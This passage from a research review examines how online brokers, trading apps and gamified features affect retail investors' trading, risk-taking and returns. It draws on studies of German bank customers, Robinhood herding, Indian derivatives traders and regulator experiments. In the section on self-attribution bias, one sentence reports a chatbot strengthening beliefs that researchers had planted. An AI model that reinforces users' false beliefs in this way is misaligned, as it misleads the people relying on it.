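Here y is a feature of the purchase, such as the asset's volatility over the past year. Smartphone is 1 for an order from a phone or tablet and 0 for any other order, and δ is a separate constant for each investor in each month. Suppose someone makes two purchases on a phone in March, with volatilities of 35% and 25%, and two on a laptop, with volatilities of 20% and 24%. The constant accounts for anything that affected all four purchases equally, such as a pay rise or a new taste for risk. The phone purchases average 30% and the laptop purchases 22%, so this investor's March purchases give an estimate of 8 percentage points for β.

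The researchers counted purchases of lottery-type assets, among other things. These assets have a below-median price, above-median volatility and an above-median chance of a rare, very large gain. Past winners and losers are assets in the top and bottom tenth by return over the previous twelve months. The table gives the difference between phone purchases and other purchases in percentage points. The last column comes from Reuter (2021), by a finance researcher who discussed the paper at a conference.

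| Feature of the purchase | App users' average | Gap, all purchases | Gap, same investor and month | Gap, same investor and day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 22% | 10.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Lottery-type asset | 12% | 7.8 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Single security, not a fund | 65% | 48.4 | 40.6 | 15.1 |
| Past winner | 17% | 13.6 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Past loser | 10% | 8.8 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

On their phones, people bought riskier and less diversified assets than they did elsewhere in the same month. They were about 50% more likely to buy a lottery-type asset or a past winner. But the gap shrinks with each stricter comparison, and when the comparison is limited to a single day, the differences for past winners and losers are barely distinguishable from chance. Reuter thought it unclear why they shrank so much. Perhaps news or a jump in the market on a given day leads people both to use their phones and to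 buy something risky. People who buy on two devices in one day may also be unusual.

The estimates also fell between drafts. In their January 2021 draft, Kalda and colleagues put the gap within the same month at 9.3 points for volatility, 8 for lottery-type assets and 12 for past winners. The July figures are a fifth to a third lower. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain.

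### Did phones create the risky trades or receive them?

A customer who bought both funds and speculative shares on a laptop might move only the speculative purchases to the phone. Phone trades would then be much riskier than laptop trades, even though the customer's portfolio was the same as before. If so, the trades left on the laptop should become safer after the app arrives.

Kalda and colleagues found that after app users made their first phone trade, their purchases on other devices became slightly more volatile and more likely to be lottery-type assets, single securities and past winners. The researchers suggest that people carried habits over from the phone. But customers chose when to start using the app, so a growing appetite for risk might explain both the app use and the riskier purchases.

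A stricter test compared iPhone and Android users at a bank that launched its app for the two phones at different times. When customers got the app depended on the bank's schedule and on their phone, which they probably had not chosen with trading in mind. In the two years before the launch, the two groups' trades had moved in step. After the launch, purchases on other devices did not become safer. In the January draft, three of the five measures rose significantly, but in the July draft only the skewness of returns, a measure of the chance of a rare large gain, did. The evidence that phone habits spread to other devices is therefore weaker than it first seemed.

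The absence of a fall is also less conclusive than it looks. If phones merely received planned trades, average volatility across all devices would stay the same, and the volatility of purchases on other devices would fall by

share of trades on the phone × gap between devices = 0.15 × 7.4 = 1.1 points

from an average of 22%. Purchases of lottery-type assets would fall by 0.8 points from 12%. Since some customers did not start using the app until well after its launch, the change to look for is smaller still, and an estimate near zero could miss it. The two tests make it unlikely that phones only moved trades around, but they leave room for part of the gap to be trades that investors had already planned.

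Kalda and colleagues also tried to find which features of phones made the difference. They found no sign that the small screen mattered, since purchases on iPads differed from those on computers about as much as purchases on iPhones did. The effect did not wear off over more than two years of use. Apps can also steer people with push notifications and lists of the day's biggest movers, but removing those movers from the data hardly changed the results.

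The time of day mattered more. The gap between phones and other devices was on average about 2.5 times as large between 5 pm and 10 pm as during exchange hours. The researchers think people decide more impulsively in the evening, when they are tired and at home or in a restaurant. The gap was smaller between 8 and 9 am, when the exchanges were also closed, which makes after-hours trading rules a less likely explanation.

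### What happened to returns

Assets that customers bought on their phones went on to have worse returns for their risk. Over the next twelve months, their Sharpe ratio was 0.14 lower than that of the same investor's other purchases in the same month, compared with an average of 0.39 for app users. This probably overstates the harm. The Sharpe ratio of a single share counts all its ups and downs as risk, including those that would cancel out in a diversified portfolio. The difference in return compared with the market was much smaller, at 0.6 percentage points over a year. Someone who replaces a whole portfolio in a year and buys 15% of it by phone would lose about

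0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 points

a year from choosing worse assets on the phone.

Reuter's main objection is that Kalda and colleagues looked at purchases but not at the sales that paid for them or the rest of the portfolio. In his example, someone has $200,000 in a retirement account that they never trade and $10,000 that they move between lottery shares. The app would do this person little overall harm. Someone who gradually swapped a diversified portfolio for two fashionable shares would lose much more, but the published comparison would not distinguish between them. The comparison also leaves out people who moved all their trading to the phone, for whom the effects could be largest, and it cannot measure whether people traded more. App users in the sample averaged 200 purchases each and the others 43, but app users had been more active from the start.

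In *Mobile Apps, Trading Behaviors, and Portfolio Performance*, Liu, Mithas and colleagues (2025) followed 20,665 customers of a large Chinese securities firm from December 2012 to November 2015. The firm launched its mobile app a year into that period. The researchers used investors who had not adopted the app to estimate how each adopter's portfolio would have done without it, and found no overall effect on performance.

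They explain this by two changes that offset each other. According to UNSW Business School's *How mobile apps rewired investor brains (but didn't boost returns)*, the app helped investors by causing an 8.3% drop in a measure of how much lack of time held them back, but hurt them by causing a 2.1% increase in their tendency to buy what had recently risen. Investors who made about half their trades by phone gained the most, about 1.63% a month. That would compound to 21% a year, which is hard to believe as the effect of an app. Liu and colleagues checked their results in several ways, but people who split their trading between a phone and a computer may well differ from others in ways the records don't show.

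A trading app can also lower returns for people who don't use it. *Smartphone Trading Technology, Investor Behavior, and Mutual Fund Performance* (Cen, 2024) studied customers of a large investment adviser before and after it released an app. Customers who adopted the app paid more attention to their funds, traded more, and moved money in and out in response to short-term returns and market mood. The funds most exposed to these customers then had the largest falls in abnormal returns, and both adopters and non-adopters earned less. When many investors leave a fund at once, its manager has to sell holdings to pay them, and everyone still in the fund shares the cost. Workers at Alpha and Omega traded for free in the same sense, since their plans spread the cost of each trade over all participants.

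### Where the three designs agree and differ

In both American studies, people traded more once access became easier. Turnover rose by 37% among the brokerage customers, from 70% to 96%, and by 45% and 64% in the two retirement plans. The retirement plans are the best evidence that access by itself creates trades, because employers opened the websites and participants saved no fees by trading online. The German study gives little evidence on how much people trade but the best evidence on what they buy. None of the three studies found that easier access led to better trades.

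The studies differ most on how much harm easier access did. Brokerage customers who went online fell well behind comparable customers who traded by telephone. Workers in the retirement plans gained nothing from their trading but lost little. In Germany, smartphone purchases did somewhat worse than other purchases, and the effect on whole portfolios is unknown.

The choice of investments may explain much of this difference. Participants at Alpha chose among 11 funds, and those at Omega among 36 investments that included the shares of only one company, so a hasty decision usually meant swapping one diversified fund for another. Brokerage and bank customers could buy any listed share, and the German customers could also buy warrants, a kind of option on a share's price. The customers Barber and Odean studied also paid for each trade. Quick access to a short list of cheap, diversified funds therefore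 carries much less risk than quick access to the whole market, even if it increases trading by as much.

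## Overconfidence, and whether losses correct it

Barber and Odean attributed the heavy trading of discount brokers' customers to overconfidence, the belief that one's information or judgement is more accurate than it is. They gave the same reason for the fall in returns among customers who switched to online trading. But account records don't show what people believed, so the explanation needs separate evidence.

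### How a tool can raise confidence more than accuracy

The charts, news, analysts' forecasts and live prices on a trading website may improve users' predictions a little while making users much more confident in them. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, some of them practising clinicians, a patient's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient. Between the first instalment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy only from 26% to 28%. This is the illusion of knowledge, the belief that more information improves one's judgement by more than it does.

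The illusion of control is the belief that one's actions affect an outcome that depends on chance. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers and later asked how much they would sell them for. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had been assigned one. Online investors who choose a share, set a price and place the order themselves may feel a similar control over the result, though their actions don't affect what the company earns.

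Self-attribution bias is the tendency to credit successes to skill and blame failures on bad luck. According to *Overconfidence and Asset Pricing*, it feeds overconfidence because high returns raise investors' opinion of their ability, but low returns do not reduce it. A tool that becomes popular during a boom will have many new users who could mistake their recent gains for skill. The customers Barber and Odean studied, for example, began trading online after a run of good returns. Some tools may also raise confidence without adding information. In an experiment by Damm and colleagues, a chatbot strengthened beliefs that the researchers had planted.

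### A model of overconfident trading

In *Volume, Volatility, Price, and Profit When All Traders Are Above Average* (1998), Odean modelled markets in which people overrate the precision of their own information. In a simplified version, an investor has a signal s, such as a tip or an impression from a chart, about how far a share will beat the market:

s = v + e

Here v is the amount by which the share will really beat the market and e is random error. If shares on average just match the market, the best estimate of v is

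estimate = w × s, where w = var(v) ÷ (var(v) + var(e))

The weight w on a signal is near 1 if the signal is mostly accurate and near 0 if it is mostly error. An overconfident investor underestimates the error and so gives the signal too much weight.

Suppose v has a standard deviation of 10% and the error has a standard deviation of 20%. The correct weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2. An investor who believes the error's standard deviation is only 10% uses a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 100), or 0.5. If a signal points to a gain of 10%, the correct estimate is 2% and the overconfident investor's is 5%. With a trading cost of 3%, an investor who uses the correct weight doesn't buy the share. The overconfident investor buys it, expects to make 2% after costs, and loses 1% on average.

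The next table shows how this changes if trading is free or the signal is worthless, meaning that its correct weight is zero.

| Signal and trading cost | Investor with the correct weight | Overconfident investor expects | Overconfident investor earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful signal, 3% cost | Does not trade | +2% | −1% |
| Useful signal, no cost | Buys and earns 2% on average | +5% | +2% |
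| Worthless signal, 3% cost | Does not trade | +2% | −3% |
| Worthless signal, no cost | Has no reason to trade | +5% | 0% |

When trading is free and the signal is useful, both investors buy and earn the same return per dollar, but the overconfident investor buys more. A standard rule in finance is to invest in proportion to the expected gain divided by its variance. The overconfident investor overestimates the gain and underestimates the variance, and so buys four times as much as the other. Under the same rule, buying twice the correct amount adds enough risk to cancel the whole benefit of trading. The overconfident investor, who buys four times the correct amount, would have been better off not trading.

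So overconfidence can do harm even when trades cost nothing. Odean similarly finds that overconfidence raises trading volume and lowers overconfident traders' expected utility, a measure of well-being that accounts for both risk and return.

Lower costs help people whose signals have some value. At a cost of 3%, the investor with the correct weight acts on signals above 15% and the overconfident one on signals above 6%, so trades on signals between 6% and 15% are mistakes. At a cost of 1%, only trades on signals between 2% and 5% are mistakes. For someone whose signals are worthless, every trade on them is a mistake, and a lower cost makes each mistake cheaper but leads to more of them.

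The shares that Odean's discount-brokerage customers bought did worse than those they sold, even before trading costs. Overrating a signal cannot explain this, so the customers must also have misread information. In a working-paper version of the 1998 study, Odean notes that people systematically give some kinds of information too much weight and others too little.

### How success can teach overconfidence

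Losses can cure a trader's overconfidence only if the trader interprets them correctly. Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, modelled traders who infer their own ability from their successes and failures but take too much credit for the successes.

Suppose skilled traders are right 60% of the time and unskilled traders 50%, and a beginner sees an even chance of being skilled. Each success should multiply the odds of being skilled by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and each failure by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. After five successes and five failures, the odds are

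1.2<sup>5</sup> × 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.82 to 1

which is a probability of 45%. Now suppose the beginner inflates the credit for each success by half, and so multiplies the odds by 1.8 instead of 1.2. After the same ten trades the odds are 6.2 to 1, a probability of 86%.

In Gervais and Odean's model, a trader's expected overconfidence rises early in a career, then falls as the trader learns their real ability. The most overconfident traders should therefore be those with short, successful records, like many users of a new tool in a rising market.

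How soon losses correct overconfidence depends on the size of the bias. In the example, an unskilled trader who inflates the credit for each success by more than about 4% never learns that they are unskilled, because each success adds more confidence than a failure removes. Even an unbiased one would typically need more than 100 trades to lower their estimate of the chance that they are skilled from 50% to 10%.

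### Do more confident people trade more?

An early test used sex as a stand-in for confidence, since psychologists had found men more overconfident than women in areas such as finance. Barber and Odean (2001), in *Boys will be Boys*, compared the accounts of men and women in over 35,000 households at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1997. They found that men traded 45% more, and that trading reduced men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72 points. The difference was larger between single men and single women, as one would expect if married couples influence each other's decisions.

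In a third of the accounts, 62.5% of men described their investment experience as good or extensive, compared with 47.8% of women, according to UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*.

This evidence is indirect, because men and women may also differ in their taste for risk or enjoyment of trading. The later study *Boys will (still) be boys* is subtitled "Gender differences in trading activity are not due to differences in confidence". Women also lost by trading, so whatever makes people trade too much affects women too.

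Markus Glaser and Martin Weber measured confidence directly by sending an online questionnaire to about 3,000 customers of an online broker and matching the replies of 215 of them to their trades. Investors who thought their skill or past performance was above average, a form of overconfidence called overplacement, traded more. Miscalibrated investors, who were too sure of their estimates and gave ranges that were too narrow, did not trade more than others, although theory predicts that they should. The sample was small and self-selected, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

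A questionnaire also can't show whether confidence leads to trading or a lucky run of trades leads to confidence. Mark Grinblatt and Matti Keloharju largely avoided this problem in a 2009 study of Finnish investors by using a psychological test that Finnish men take on entering military service, usually years before the trades studied. They defined overconfidence as the part of a man's self-confidence that his measured abilities did not explain, and used speeding tickets to measure sensation seeking, the enjoyment of novelty and risk. Overconfident men traded more, and so did people with more speeding tickets.

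### Thrills, gambling or overconfidence

Some people may trade mainly because they enjoy it. Daniel Dorn and Paul Sengmueller found that German brokerage customers who said they enjoyed investing or gambling replaced their portfolios at about twice the rate of others. If so, they may knowingly pay for the entertainment, as they would for a cinema ticket, whereas people who have simply misjudged the odds get nothing in return for their losses.

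Liu, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Taming the Bias Zoo*, compared the possible motives in one group of investors. In September 2018 they surveyed customers at branches of China's ten largest brokers and matched the answers to trading records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. They dropped people who finished the survey in under three minutes, which left 11,268.

Asking people to rank their motives would have been unreliable, because agreement depends on how a question is worded. The researchers instead estimated which answers went with higher turnover:

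Turnover = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × motive 1 + b<sub>2</sub> × motive 2 + … + ε

An unflattering question may make everyone less likely to agree, but this changes only the constant b<sub>0</sub>. The other coefficients still measure how much more people with each motive trade.

Two motives stood out when all were tested together. Perceived information advantage, the belief that one knows more than other investors, was associated with up to 24 percentage points more turnover a month, and a preference for gambling with up to 21 points more. Turnover had a standard deviation of 123 points, so most of the differences between investors remained unexplained. The extra trading associated with perceived information advantage cost investors about 0.7% a year in fees, and the extra trading associated with gambling cost about 0.6%. Only 18% of respondents reported an information advantage and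 37% a taste for gambling, while several motives that over 60% endorsed explained less.

Sensation seeking predicted turnover when the researchers tested it alone, but its effect mostly disappeared once they controlled for the other motives. The Finnish speeding tickets may also have partly reflected a taste for gambling, which Grinblatt and Keloharju did not measure separately.

Perceived information advantage is close to what Odean's model assumes, so the Chinese result supports the model better than Glaser and Weber's result does. Someone can give a sensible range for next year's market return and still trust a tip about one company too much.

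The gambling result also suggests that people misjudge the odds. Liu and colleagues asked respondents whether they hoped to get rich quickly by picking a few blockbuster shares. A second question described shares as lottery tickets, with small losses in exchange for a small chance of a big gain. Agreement with the first question, which did not mention that big gains are rare, predicted turnover much better. Heavy traders therefore seem to be drawn to the prize without thinking about how unlikely it is, so it is hard to describe them as knowingly buying entertainment.

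Investors also misjudged costs, but this didn't explain how much they traded. Almost 70% of respondents underestimated the cost of a round trip, and more than half said they rarely or never considered costs. These respondents traded no more than others. A randomly chosen half of the respondents also saw an illustrated message about how trading costs reduce returns, but it didn't affect their turnover. The model predicts this when trades are cheap. A round trip in China cost about 0.15% to 0.26%, so someone who expects to gain 5% has little reason to care.

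The survey's respondents were richer and better educated than most investors, and errors in their answers could make a real motive look unimportant. The estimates are correlations, except for the test of the message about costs.

### Do losing traders improve or leave?

People can learn from losses by trading better or by quitting. *Learning by Trading* (2010), by Amit Seru, Tyler Shumway and Noah Stoffman, follows individual investors over nine years. Some improved with experience, while others stopped trading after finding out that they were poor at it. Quitting accounted for a substantial part of the learning.

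Ignoring the people who quit makes traders seem to learn faster than they do. Suppose 50 beginners lose 10% a year and another 50 break even, for an average loss of 5%. If half of the losers quit, the average loss among the remaining 75 traders falls to 3.3%, even though nobody has improved.

Trading at a loss for a while could be a sensible way to find out whether one has skill. Barber, Odean and colleagues tested this idea on Taiwanese day traders in *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020). Unprofitable traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones, as the idea predicts, but they kept trading longer than they would have if they were only testing their skill. People with a record of losses still accounted for 74% of day-trading volume, and the researchers expected 97% of day traders to lose money in future.

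Day traders in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, have done no better. Patankar and Rath (2026) review the evidence in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a study for the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). In Taiwan, 3,470 futures day traders lost an average of NT$61,500 each after costs, and the more experienced ones showed no more skill. In Brazil, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed people who began day trading share-index futures. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and only 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage. These results are especially poor if the worst traders quit first, because those who lasted 300 days should then have been better than the average beginner.

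### India's derivatives traders

India has by far the most data on this question. Its derivatives market consists of futures and options. The buyer of an option pays a premium for the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price for a limited time. If the asset's price does not move far enough before the option expires, the buyer loses the whole premium.

Patankar and Rath examined the records of 7.86 million individuals who traded derivatives in the year to March 2026, about 90% of all such traders. After costs, 87.7% of them lost money. The whole group's net loss was ₹917 billion, or about ₹117,000 per trader. Among traders whose incomes SEBI knew, about three-quarters declared less than ₹500,000 a year.

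Trading costs explain only part of this. About 82% of the traders lost money even before costs, and costs of about ₹250 billion made up roughly 27% of the group's net loss. In derivatives, one side's gain before costs is the other side's loss. Across the whole market, individuals lost ₹722 billion before costs. Firms trading with their own money gained ₹445 billion of that money, foreign funds gained ₹139 billion, and other institutions gained the rest. Trading firms and foreign funds that used algorithms made almost all of the profits in those two groups. An individual's signal therefore has to be better than a professional's to be worth trading on, which makes overrating it especially expensive.

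Most of these traders also seemed to be risking more than a small part of their savings. Of those who traded in the two years to March 2026, 35% had no shares or share funds at the end. People with less than ₹100,000 in shares made up 78% of traders and bore 70% of the losses. Some may have had bank deposits or property, which SEBI's records do not cover.

In August 2026, SEBI published a second study, on traders' behaviour. Among people in their first year of trading derivatives, 91.0% lost money. The share was 94.4% for those with two consecutive years of trading, 96.5% for those with four and 95.3% for those with five, according to Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose*.

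The headline overstates the evidence. *Win Rate, Capital, Experience*, a forum summary of the study, describes the five-year figure as a cumulative loss. If the other figures are cumulative too, they should rise with time even if traders' skill doesn't change, because a person who loses in most years is more likely to be behind after four years than after one. Results for a single year are a fairer test. In the year to March 2026, 87.8% of new traders and 87.7% of returning traders lost money, so experience made almost no difference to the chance of losing. Returning traders lost more than twice as much on average, ₹135,716 compared with ₹58,620, partly because they traded more.

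Of the people who traded in all five years to March 2026, 65.6% lost money every year and 0.5% made money every year. Between 8.5% and 12.3% of all traders made a profit in each of those years. If each year's result were a matter of luck, about one person in 120,000 would have made money five years running, but one in 200 did. Some of these consistent winners probably have real skill, and others may use a strategy that wins often and occasionally loses heavily.

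Selling options can bring steady small gains and occasional large losses, because the seller collects a premium and pays out when the price moves a long way. In SEBI's sample, only about 44% of people who mainly sold options lost money, but the losers lost an average of ₹5.17 million, compared with ₹130,000 for people who only bought them. These figures come from a small number of sellers. Still, years of steady premiums could easily persuade a seller that they are skilled, until one large loss shows otherwise.

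### Who continues after losing

In an earlier SEBI study, 2.44 million people lost money in both the year to March 2022 and the year after. In the third year, 76.3% of them traded again, according to ThePrint. In the latest figures, between 90% and 92% of people who had lost money in the two previous years and kept trading lost again.

About 4.6 million people, or 43% of those who traded derivatives in the year to March 2025, did not trade them the following year. The year before, 2.6 million had stopped. Learning may explain some of the increase, but SEBI had also raised the minimum contract size and restricted the weekly contracts that many small traders used, and the government had raised the tax on trades. Patankar and Rath do not claim to separate these causes.

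Traders who quit were hardly more likely to have lost money in their last quarter than traders were in any quarter. Outlook Money reports that 86% to 89% of those who stopped had lost money in their last quarter. About 85% of all traders' quarters were losing ones. The median final loss was 2.2 times the trader's average profit in earlier winning quarters, but losses were usually larger than gains. The median loss in any losing quarter was ₹10,525, and the median gain in a winning one was ₹4,366. These figures give little support to press coverage suggesting that a single large loss often drives people out, though for a tenth of the losing traders who quit, the final loss was more than 30 times their usual profit.

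People with large past gains or losses were more likely to keep trading than people with small ones, and whether they had won or lost made little difference. Of those who had made more than ₹1 million over the three years to March 2024, 88% traded again in the next two years, as did about 88% of those who had lost more than ₹1 million. Among those who had gained or lost less than ₹100,000, 53% to 55% did. Rachana Baid, dean of a training institute that SEBI founded, argues in NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026) that big winners stay because they believe they are good at trading, and big losers because leaving would make the loss final. A simpler explanation is that people with large gains or losses were the most active traders to begin with, and active traders are less likely to stop. Baid also argues that self-attribution keeps losers confident, but concedes that no dataset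 measures it directly.

Only 4.7% of the people who had lost more than ₹1 million made a profit in the next two years, compared with 48% of those who had gained as much. A person's own record is therefore a much more specific guide to their prospects than the fact that nine in ten traders lose. Baid suggests that traders discount the general figure because each assumes it describes someone else. The Chinese message about trading costs had no effect, but it did not include each investor's own results. Baid wants brokers to show customers their total profit or loss after costs at every login, and to offer annual loss limits that customers set themselves and can raise only after a delay. Baid recommends that SEBI test these measures in randomised trials before making any of them compulsory.

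## Trading apps: how prompts, rankings and rewards steer trades

Overconfidence helps explain why people trade too much, but whether thousands of them buy the same share on the same day depends on what they notice. A trading app's designers control much of that by choosing which shares appear on the home screen, which price moves trigger a message, and what customers see after placing an order. Regulators call such features digital engagement practices. Gamification is the subset that borrows from games by using points, prizes, rankings and celebratory effects.

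### How attention turns into buying

Investors can choose from thousands of shares to buy but usually have only a few to sell. On an average day between 2018 and 2020, Robinhood's customers held about 7,200 different securities between them, but only about three each.

Few people compare thousands of companies before buying a share. They choose from the handful they have noticed, perhaps in the news, on a forum or in a list on the app. Researchers call this attention-driven buying, and it can affect prices. For example, a share jumps or plunges and appears on many people's screens at once. Many of them buy it within hours, but few can sell it because few already own it. If the company is small, the rush of orders pushes the price too high. The price falls back as the buying slows, some early buyers sell at a profit and professional traders bet against the share. People who bought near the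 peak lose money.

Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, looked for this pattern in the number of Robinhood customers holding each security, which was public until August 2020. On an average day, ten securities accounted for 35% of Robinhood customers' net buying, compared with 24% for American retail investors in general. Selling was less concentrated in both groups, as expected if people can sell only what they own.

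In a 2021 draft, Barber and colleagues defined a herding episode as a day on which a security was in the top 0.5% for growth in its number of holders. They found 4,884 episodes, about nine a day. On average, the security gained 1,100 holders and its price rose 14% that day, but it lagged the market by 4.7% over the next 20 trading days. If the market stayed flat, a $10 share would rise to $11.40 and then fall to about $10.86. Anyone who bought at the end of the first day would have lost money, though people who already owned the share would still be ahead.

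The bigger the rush, the worse the later return:

| Rise in the number of holders in one day | Episodes | Abnormal return over the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | More than 20,000 | −1.8% |
| Top 0.5% of securities each day | 4,884 | −4.7% |
| 750% or more | 45 | −19.6% |

Most of the 14% rise came at the opening of the market, before most customers could buy, so the jump attracted the buyers more than they caused it. Shares often fall back a little after a jump, but that probably doesn't explain all of the later losses, because the securities still lost between 2.6% and 2.9% over five days when Barber and colleagues controlled for recent returns. Securities whose price had dropped overnight before customers rushed in fell by a further 1.5% to 2.3%, whereas ordinary reversal would have made them rise.

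Early buyers might still have gained more than late buyers lost. To check, Barber and colleagues compared customers' average buying and selling prices from ten days before each episode to 20 days after it. As a group, customers lost 4.3%, which was 5.5% worse than if they had put the same money into an index fund on the same days.

Shares in companies worth less than $1 billion lost about 4% in the five days after an episode, while those in larger companies showed no clear effect. Professionals seem to have noticed, because short selling (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less) rose sharply during the episodes, even after allowing for news and price moves. Robinhood's public counts may have helped them find shares to short.

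### Why the crowd as a whole did well

Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, also studied Robinhood customers' holdings, but reached a much more favourable conclusion. Welch combined the holdings into one portfolio to approximate the average household's. This portfolio had a positive abnormal return from mid-2018 to mid-2020. Customers added to their holdings when the market fell in March 2020, and gained from the recovery. They showed some interest in fashionable companies such as cannabis producers, but mostly favoured large, heavily traded ones.

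Both results can be true because herding episodes involved only a small part of what customers owned. Nine episodes a day with 1,100 new holders each add up to about 208,000 new positions in a month of 21 trading days. Customers held just under 15 million positions on an average day, so about 1.4% of them were recent purchases of this kind. If all positions were the same size and each new one lost 4.7%, the combined portfolio would lose

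0.014 × 4.7% = 0.07% a month

or about 0.8% a year. Gains on large companies could easily hide a loss of that size.

Barber and colleagues also measured the return on customers' combined holdings and could not distinguish the abnormal return from zero. This is less favorable than Welch's result, but in both studies customers as a group did not lag their benchmark.

Neither study shows how individual customers did. The counts are of people, not dollars, so a customer with $50,000 in one share is treated the same as one with $50. Someone who put a whole account into each day's most popular small companies would have lost heavily while the crowd did well. Two years ending in a rebound are also a short test of investors' judgement.

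### Did the app cause the herding?

Half of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors, who might chase eye-catching shares on any app. To separate the app's effect from its users' habits, Barber and colleagues studied Robinhood's "Top Mover" list, which showed the 20 shares with the day's largest price changes, rises and falls together. Most financial websites list gainers and losers separately and give gainers more prominence.

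If the list influences Robinhood's customers, they should buy the day's big losers as eagerly as its big gainers. They bought slightly more of the losers. Retail investors in general bought far fewer losers than gainers. For them, a fall rather than a rise reduced buying about as much as a drop of ten places in the ranking.

Robinhood might simply attract more bargain hunters, so the researchers added a stricter test. The list left out companies worth less than $300 million, so they compared companies just above that cutoff with companies just below it whose prices had moved by a similar amount. This method, a regression discontinuity, assumes the two groups are alike except that only one can appear on the list. Customers' buying jumped at $300 million but not at $250 million, where nothing about the list changed. The researchers had to infer each day's list from price data, but errors in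 the inferred list would tend to blur a jump, not create one.

### What happened when Robinhood went down

Robinhood's platform failed for almost the whole trading day on 2 March 2020, and for shorter periods on 3 March and 18 June. Other brokers' customers could keep trading, so the drop in retail trading shows how much of that trading came from Robinhood. On 2 March, retail investors' share of all trades fell by 0.7 percentage points across the market, about 6% of its usual level. It fell by 5.2 points (36%) in the 50 stocks most popular on Robinhood and by 4.9 points (28%) in the 50 stocks most likely to attract herding.

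The absolute figures are probably too low, because the usual method of identifying retail trades misses many of them. The comparison between shares is more reliable, unless the method misses many more trades in some shares than in others. Trading rebounded in the hour after service returned on 3 March, so customers had postponed some of their trades.

Eaton, Green, Roseman and Wu used Robinhood's outages to study how its customers affect the market for everyone else. According to Barber and colleagues' summary, prices became less volatile and shares easier to trade while those customers were locked out. Ozik, Sadka and Shen found that the broader surge in retail trading during the pandemic generally narrowed bid-ask spreads. The results may differ because an outage removes one broker's customers, who often buy the same shares at the same time, while the surge included people trading for many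 different reasons.

### Experiments on points, lists and leaderboards

A live app has many features, and people choose whether to use it. An experiment can add one feature for randomly chosen users and keep everything else the same. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the province's market regulator, commissioned one for its *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022). The 2,430 Canadian participants each had $10,000 in play money to invest in six invented companies over seven simulated weeks. They earned a little more real money if their portfolios did well.

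Some participants received points for buying or selling, and others saw a list of the most traded shares. Participants who earned points made 39% more trades than the control group, even though the points were worth at most eight cents. Those who saw the list did not trade more often, but they were 14% more likely to trade the shares on it. The list's effect is consistent with the results from Robinhood's list, although Kalda and colleagues found that leaving out the day's biggest movers made little difference among German bank customers. The OSC notes that those customers were 45 years old on average, with nine years' experience, and that younger beginners may be easier to influence.

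Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican tested celebratory messages and achievement badges in an online experiment. Trading volume rose by 5.2%, and by 12.5% among participants who said they preferred such platforms. These participants tended to know less about finance.

*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, run for Britain's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The researchers gave 9,140 people 10,000 experimental pounds each, worth 50p, to divide among nine investments. Participants then had five minutes to trade or to earn a penny for each short code they copied out. All the investments grew at the same average rate and every trade after the start cost 2%, so the best plan was to invest everything at the start and then copy codes instead of trading.

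A control group saw a plain app. Each of the other groups saw one extra feature:

| Feature | Trades per person | Share of trades in the riskiest investments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 36% |
| Push notifications about price moves | +1.5 | +3.5 points |
| Points that improved the odds in a £10 prize draw | +1.6 | +2 points |
| Prices flashing red and green | No clear change | No clear change |
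| Leaderboard of successful traders | No clear change | No clear change |

The prize draw raised trading by 12%, although each person's chance of winning was worth only about a tenth of a penny. All four features drew people away from the paid task of copying codes, and they copied 8% to 25% fewer. None of the features led people to open the page on risk and past performance more often, and people who saw flashing prices opened it 10% less.

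None of the features made the average final portfolio riskier or less diversified. But among participants under 35, every feature except flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio. Flashing prices and the leaderboard affected trading more among people with low financial literacy. Women responded more than men to notifications and the prize draw.

Points had a much larger effect in Ontario, at 39%, than in Britain. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the 2% fee in their British experiment discouraged trading, whereas the Ontario experiment charged nothing. The large American brokers now charge no commission either, so the Ontario experiment is closer to their apps in this respect.

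Leaderboards produced the least consistent results. In Britain, the leaderboard did not raise the number of trades, but people bought 6% more shares in total. In *Gamification Revisited*, the OSC's follow-up with 3,509 Canadians, participants who saw how their weekly returns ranked against others' made 14% fewer trades than the control group, although the OSC had expected them to make more.

The Canadian follow-up also tested a feed of invented user posts. Participants who saw it put 12% more of their trading volume into the shares that the posts promoted. A table of how many users had bought and sold each share conveyed much the same message but had no such effect. People may respond more to someone's enthusiasm than to the number of people trading a share.

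### What play money cannot show

In the British experiment, none of the features had a measurable effect on earnings, but it could hardly have detected one. Each extra trade lowered returns by about 0.1 percentage points, so the 1.5 extra trades that notifications caused would cost 0.15 points. Returns varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 28.6 points, and each group had about 1,830 people. The standard error of the difference between two groups was therefore about

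28.6 × √(2 ÷ 1,830) = 0.95 points

so an effect much smaller than two points would look like chance.

The small stakes also make the results harder to apply to real trading. The control group averaged 13.6 trades in five minutes when the best number was zero, which suggests that many participants treated it as a game. People with their savings at risk might be more careful, or more easily excited. The experiment could not show whether a feature loses its effect after some months or becomes a habit, whether it persuades people to open an account or deposit more, or what happens when an app combines several features.

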